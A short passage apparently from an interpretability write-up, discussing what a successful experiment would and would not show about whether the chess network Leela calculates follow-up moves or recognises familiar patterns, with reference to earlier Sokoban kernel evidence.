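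Success would be good evidence that Leela uses the represented follow-up to choose its first move. It would not show whether Leela had calculated the follow-up or recognised it as part of a familiar pattern. Settling that would require evidence like that from the Sokoban kernels, which here would mean finding parts of Leela that work out what the board would look like after a move.
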